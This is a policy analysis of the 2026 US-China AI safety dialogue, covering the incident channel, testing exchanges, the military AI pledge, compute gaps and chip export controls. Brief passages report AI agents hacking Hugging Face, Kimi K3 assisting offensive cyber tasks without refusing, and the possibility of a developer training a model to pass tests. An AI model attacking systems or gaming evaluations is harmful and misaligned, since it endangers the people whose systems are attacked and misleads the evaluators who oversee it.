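Bessent described the next steps on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

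Bessent described the channel as agreed and the exchange on testing as something he expected. Neither China's September list nor its account of the leaders' next meeting mentions testing, so Beijing has neither accepted nor refused in public. The offer would require little, since best practices can be as general as the participants like and Bessent did not ask to see how any Chinese model had performed.

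Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, before they joined Putin for the three-power declaration, which does not mention AI. According to the account China published that day, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue, the channel, testing or military decisions.

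Bessent gave the American account of the outcome in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump told reporters the same day that the two leaders would put in place some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times report, *Bessent*. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for details before publication.

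Bessent gave two versions of the military pledge in the same interview. One covers any military decision that AI makes. The other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow an army to automate most of the fighting, including the choice of targets, once a commander had ordered the attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He said that without defined limits, commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendation under the pressure of war.

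Washington has announced Chinese consent too early before, when Trump claimed in 2019 that China wanted a three-way nuclear deal. Bessent's claim is more believable, because Xi's published words support it and China had already accepted human control over nuclear use. But Xi did not himself state the commitment that Bessent said he made. By 28 November neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

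### Does the channel work, and has the dialogue met?

Two months after the agreement, there was no public sign that the incident channel was working. VOA noted that Bessent did not say in his 10 November remarks whether it was operational, and Xi did not mention it in his published remarks nine days later. No published account names the office in either capital that would send or receive an alert.

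The dialogue has met once if the New York meeting of 20 September counts, and both governments seem to count it. Bessent said then that the dialogue had been established and might meet again in two months, and both governments called the November session the "next" exchange. Anadolu, however, reported that the first talks would be in November. The New York meeting took place alongside trade talks and before the leaders had formally agreed to create the dialogue.

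The accounts of the Shenzhen summit by Xinhua, VOA and Reuters mention no separate session in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the two governments' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier, and that a working group on agriculture would follow (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

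### Test results and computing power

The United States can test many Chinese models without China's help because it can download them. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, published its own results for three DeepSeek models. It found that they lagged behind leading American models and that attackers could hijack them more easily. Test results for models that a company keeps private or has not yet released would give the earliest warning of a dangerous capability, but only the developer or the Chinese government could supply them.

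Washington has turned to American companies for facts about China's computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large AI models with potentially dangerous cyber abilities. In his November interview, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it may buy under licence. He inferred that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind".

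Researchers have proposed asking for much more. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, describes a system for verifying limits on training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and developers would keep a record of how they trained it. Inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots, and would track where the chips were so that nobody could train a model on hidden ones. The system is meant to let a country prove that it is obeying a limit without handing over the model. Washington has not proposed any such limit to China.

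Some Chinese scientists have supported disclosure between governments. In Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in calling on states to agree on registering advanced models, disclosing information about them and reporting incidents. The Chinese signatories did not speak for their government. Beijing has so far agreed with Washington only on reporting incidents, and has not said what counts as one.

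## Whether the nuclear record predicts China's response on AI disclosure

Anyone who had used China's silence on the nuclear hotline to predict its answer on an AI incident channel would have been wrong, at least on paper. There is still a case for expecting China's nuclear habits to return once Washington asks for more than a phone line:

1. China declines to reveal its capabilities to a stronger rival.
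2. China is behind the United States in AI.
3. So China will decline to disclose information about its AI, or will attach the conditions it attached to nuclear talks.

This argument is an inference from the two records, and neither government has put it in these terms. It assumes that Chinese leaders see information about AI the way they see information about warheads, as something an enemy could use against them.

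### Does China hide from stronger rivals?

China does not refuse all disclosure to stronger rivals. Russia has almost nine times as many warheads as China, yet China has agreed since 2009 to warn it of missile launches. China also admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, and it told Washington in advance about its 2024 missile test. The record suggests that China withholds facts that would help the United States weaken it, above all the size of its arsenal, and avoids ongoing obligations to a government that it believes wants to contain it.

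Fu Cong defended nuclear secrecy as protection against a first strike. A first strike could not destroy China's AI models, since copies of many of them sit on computers around the world. The closest equivalent threat is that the US can cut off the supply of advanced chips through export controls. An accurate list of who holds which chips would show Washington whom to target.

Some of those chips are in China illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022, which Epoch uses as a unit of computing power.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power China had. Fu's reasoning therefore applies well to computing power but poorly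 to what the models can do, because Chinese companies want customers to know how good their models are.

### How far behind is China?

China's lag looks small if one compares what the models can do and very large if one compares the computing power behind them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it did worse than a model seven months older that was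 not among the best even when it was new. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

These results cover hacking only, and AISI warns against extending them to other skills. They may also understate the current lag. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them as quickly. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. The results could also overstate the lag, because AISI tested only models that Chinese companies had chosen to publish,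 and unpublished ones could be closer to the frontier.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Apart from the first row, the figures below come from Epoch AI.

| What is compared | Estimate | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skills of published Chinese models, mid-2026 | Match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier | Months |
| AI computing power since 2022, by where it ended up | United States 72%, China about 10% | About 7 to 1 |
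| Largest AI data centre in the world and Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Horinger has 7% of the capacity | About 14 to 1 |
| Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei will make in 2026 | Nvidia 23 million H100-equivalents, Huawei 880,000 | About 26 to 1 |
| Huawei's best chip in 2026 | Half the arithmetic performance of the H100 of 2022 | About four years |

Comparing Nvidia with Huawei exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells chips all over the world and China uses foreign chips as well as its own. The 7 to 1 ratio is the fairest of these ratios for comparing the countries. It may still understate the gap, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. China is also unlikely to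 catch up soon. Epoch AI expects, in its study of Huawei's plans, that the company's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

China is behind on every measure in the table. A lag of a few months would not support the Foreign Ministry's usual line that the two countries' forces are not of the same magnitude, but the 7 to 1 ratio in computing power would, since it is close to the 8 to 1 ratio of total warheads.

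### What would an arsenal-size condition for AI look like?

A Chinese official could adapt Fu's argument and say that the United States must come down to China's level of computing power before China discusses its own. Neither of the Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings contains such a demand, and it would be an odd one. Fu could ask for American cuts because China said it did not want a large arsenal itself. But China does want more computing power, so it would gain more from buying American chips than from the closure of American data centres.

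The natural AI version of the condition is therefore a demand that Washington lift its export controls first. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the controls "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). But that demand concerns how Washington treats China, so it is closer to the political-atmosphere condition that Lin Jian used in 2024 than to Fu's numerical one.

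China could also easily adapt its claim that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary responsibility", and argue that the United States should disclose first. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing says that it wants specialised AI for industry and everyday life, not an all-powerful "superintelligence", and that the danger to the world comes from the United States, where the federal government leaves private companies largely unchecked. Beijing could cite the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, which belonged to an American company.

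None of this gives China a good reason to refuse an incident alert, but China ignored the nuclear hotline without a good reason, so it might refuse an alert too.

### Where AI differs from warheads

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own nearly all the advanced AI models in both countries, so an official who wanted to disclose something would first have to get it from a company. That makes it easier for Beijing to avoid a request without refusing it, by saying that it does not have the information. Companies could also share information themselves without either government conceding anything. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported in September that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That same month, however, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, which makes such sharing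 harder.

The largest difference from the nuclear case is that Chinese companies publish their models. AISI learned what GLM-5.2 could do without Beijing's help, and some of what outside testers found was unflattering. The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of hacking skills, and Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without refusing. Beijing would lose little by discussing these public findings, but Washington would also gain little. It would soon want to ask about what the companies do not publish, such as unreleased models and the chips used to train them. Publication therefore makes it easier to discuss testing in general, but hardly any easier to get a declaration of training runs.

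AI also has no inspection regime, so China has no equivalent of New START to reject and American requests can start small. For the same reason, neither side has a tested way to check that the other is telling the truth, and the best-known proposal, Yonadav Shavit's system of chip snapshots and training records, is still only a design. China's acceptance of chemical inspectors suggests that it might one day let an international body into data centres under rules that bound every country. The United States would probably object first, since Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in November that Washington opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

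Outsiders can learn some things about China's AI data centers without inspectors, as they did about its missile silos. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the Horinger site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though satellite images cannot show what was trained there.

The strongest ground for expecting China to be more forthcoming about AI incidents than it was about nuclear risks is that its leaders have a domestic reason to want warnings. The danger from AI is less hypothetical than an accidental nuclear launch, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and criminals inside China can misuse published models too. Chinese leaders had no such reason to want launch notices from a country that was not about to fire on them. The risk of an AI accident that hurts both countries is a weaker ground,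 because an accidental nuclear launch could also have hurt both, and that did not persuade Beijing to set up a hotline with Washington.

### The chip controls of November 2026

Lin's reasoning in 2024 implied that China could not continue one set of talks while the United States damaged its interests elsewhere. This reasoning was tested in November 2026, in a case that bears directly on AI.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, from which Washington thinks chips are likely to reach China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a US licence to provide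 large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies had been renting this computing power abroad to train their models. CNA reports that companies based in the United States are exempt from the shipment licences and that the rule took effect on the day of the summit.

The rule came from the same people who run the AI dialogue. A Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue and had spent months pushing for action against China's access to the chips.

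Beijing objected but did not cancel anything. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States pressed ahead. Xi still met Trump two days later and called for more communication on AI safety.

It is less clear whether the officials' own talks continued. Bessent was due to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel. Bessent later mentioned a conversation with Chinese officials, so the two probably met, but neither government's published account describes what they said about AI.

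Bessent's explanation is that safety and rivalry are separate subjects. He told CNBC that the pledge to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. If Beijing agrees, it is now protecting AI talks from other disputes, as Jake Sullivan had asked it to do with nuclear talks.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, gives a different reason in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. She thinks Beijing sees that divisions in Washington are driving the new curbs and that Trump is "Xi's best option" for stopping more of them. On this view, the AI talks survived because they were part of the relationship with Trump that Xi was protecting, and they would be as fragile as that relationship. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the summit the friendliest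 of the year but warned that it would not change Washington's choice to compete with China.

Beijing may also be waiting for Washington's next move. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Beijing had prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile until then. If China does retaliate, it might not do so through the talks. When the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded a month later with controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. These controls give China strong leverage in this dispute that it lacked when it suspended nuclear consultations over arms sales to Taiwan, so it has less need to suspend meetings as a penalty.

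The least encouraging possibility is that there was little to suspend. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, a repost of a news report, cites people familiar with the discussions who said the alert mechanism was not yet working and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contacts between senior officials. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the Chinese see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

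The timing fits Garcia Herrero's and Guo Shan's explanations better than Bessent's. Xi had several reasons to be pleasant to Trump that week, including a tariff truce that runs only to 10 January 2027. Cancelling a dialogue that had produced almost nothing would have spoiled the occasion for no gain. Beijing also stopped answering after the November 2023 consultation and gave no reason for eight months, so little can be inferred from a few quiet days.

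Beijing could already make a similar statement about AI. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026) that the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it introduced. Lin made much the same demand in 2024, calling on Washington to "create necessary conditions." Xi also pressed Trump on Taiwan at the summit, so an arms sale to Taiwan could disturb the AI dialogue as easily as a chip rule could.

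The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April, would be a better test of linkage than the November rule. It would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA was likely to be "a pretty big red line". If it passed and Chinese officials still attended the next AI session, linkage would look weak in AI talks.

### What Washington would give in return

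In nuclear talks, the United States could ask for openness partly because it had declassified the size of its own stockpile. Its position is weaker on AI because the leading American companies keep their best models private, and AISI notes that the most capable models it has tested have consistently been closed. Fu claimed in 2020 that China was the most transparent of the nuclear powers about its doctrine. A Chinese official could make a similar claim about AI models today and would have better evidence for it.

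The administration also treats America's lead in AI as a form of defence. Bessent said on 20 November that "our best protection" against foreign AI is for American laboratories "to maintain their substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". A government that thinks this way will hesitate to show a rival where its models are strong or where their safeguards fail. But it would have to do so to get Chinese test results in exchange, and it would have to persuade or compel American companies to hand over their own results.

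Chips would be the obvious thing to offer instead. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the September talks excluded export controls, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Trump said on 20 November that China should get only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). So Washington is asking for information without offering what China most wants in return. It did the same with the trilateral nuclear proposal, when officials could not tell George Perkovich what they might give Beijing.

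### Three requests and the likely answers

The likelihoods below are rough judgements from the two records, not published forecasts. Each is for the end of 2027.

| Request | What would count as acceptance | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Both governments confirm that named offices are running the channel | About 60% |
| | China reports a serious incident in China that was not already public | About 10% |
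| Testing methods | Both governments confirm that their officials have compared how they test advanced models | About 55% |
| | They run agreed tests on the same model and share the results | About 10% |
| Training runs | China gives Washington a list of its large training runs and the computing power they used | Under 3% |

China has already accepted **an incident alert** in writing, but it is not yet clear whether the channel will work. An alert would reveal little, and the sender could keep it vague. The mechanism also brings some prestige. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, that it "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement specifies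 what should happen after an alert.

Using the channel is a much harder step. China's launch notices concerned tests it had planned, and it chose when to send them. An incident notice would tell a government that might respond with sanctions about an unplanned failure, probably at a company with reasons to hide it. China also tends to close channels when relations sour, as it did in 2010, 2022 and 2024.

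An agreed definition of an incident and a practice exercise would each improve the odds. The best encouragement would be for Washington to go first by disclosing an American incident that affected China before journalists reported it. A new arms package for Taiwan or the passage of the MATCH Act would lower the odds of both outcomes.

An exchange of testing methods resembles what China has been willing to do on nuclear weapons. China would rather explain its doctrine than give facts about its forces, and a method of testing is closer to doctrine than to a warhead count. It also led the five nuclear powers in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms, a task about as demanding as a first exchange on testing would be. Neither the arsenal-size condition nor Fu's defence of secrecy gives China a reason to refuse.

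China's distrust might carry over from nuclear arms control to AI disclosure. Chinese officials who see nuclear arms control as a way to keep China down could easily see Bessent's plan to spread American best practices the same way. They would also worry about how a standard treats downloadable models. AISI points out that anyone who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards, so a standard that treated this as a serious danger would count against most of the models that Chinese companies publish.

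The United States has its own reason to keep the exchange general. Sharing detailed test questions would reveal what American officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to pass the tests. Joint testing is therefore much less likely than a seminar. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together, but they are close allies, and they were testing a model that neither had built. An ordinary exchange would be more likely if the two sides started with dangers that neither wants to see spread, such as AI help with biological weapons, and less likely if Washington used the results to justify a ban on Chinese models.

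The nuclear record is a good guide to whether China would declare its training runs, and it suggests that China would refuse. A useful declaration would state how much computing power each large run used, where the chips were and perhaps what data went into the training. For China, that could expose smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, and it might show whether companies had trained their models on the output of American ones. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A declaration would help American investigators explain the difference.

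Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that she doubted China would want a discussion that drew attention to its spying or endangered "any supply networks it has built". She was speaking about the Shenzhen talks in general, but her point applies most strongly to AI disclosure.

China could avoid some of this by declaring only totals, but Washington could not check them, and a request for more detail would meet the same objection Fu made to publishing warhead numbers. The United States has not asked for such a declaration or shown any willingness to make its own, which alone would keep the likelihood of a Chinese declaration close to zero.

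Catching up in chips would not necessarily make Beijing more open, since the growth of its nuclear arsenal has not made it more willing to say how many warheads it has. A US promise not to use China's AI declarations to enforce export controls would help more, though Congress would probably attack it. Sending the declarations to an international body instead of to Washington, as China does for its chemical industry, would also help more. A serious accident during a training run might change minds in both capitals, but only if both governments learned of it.
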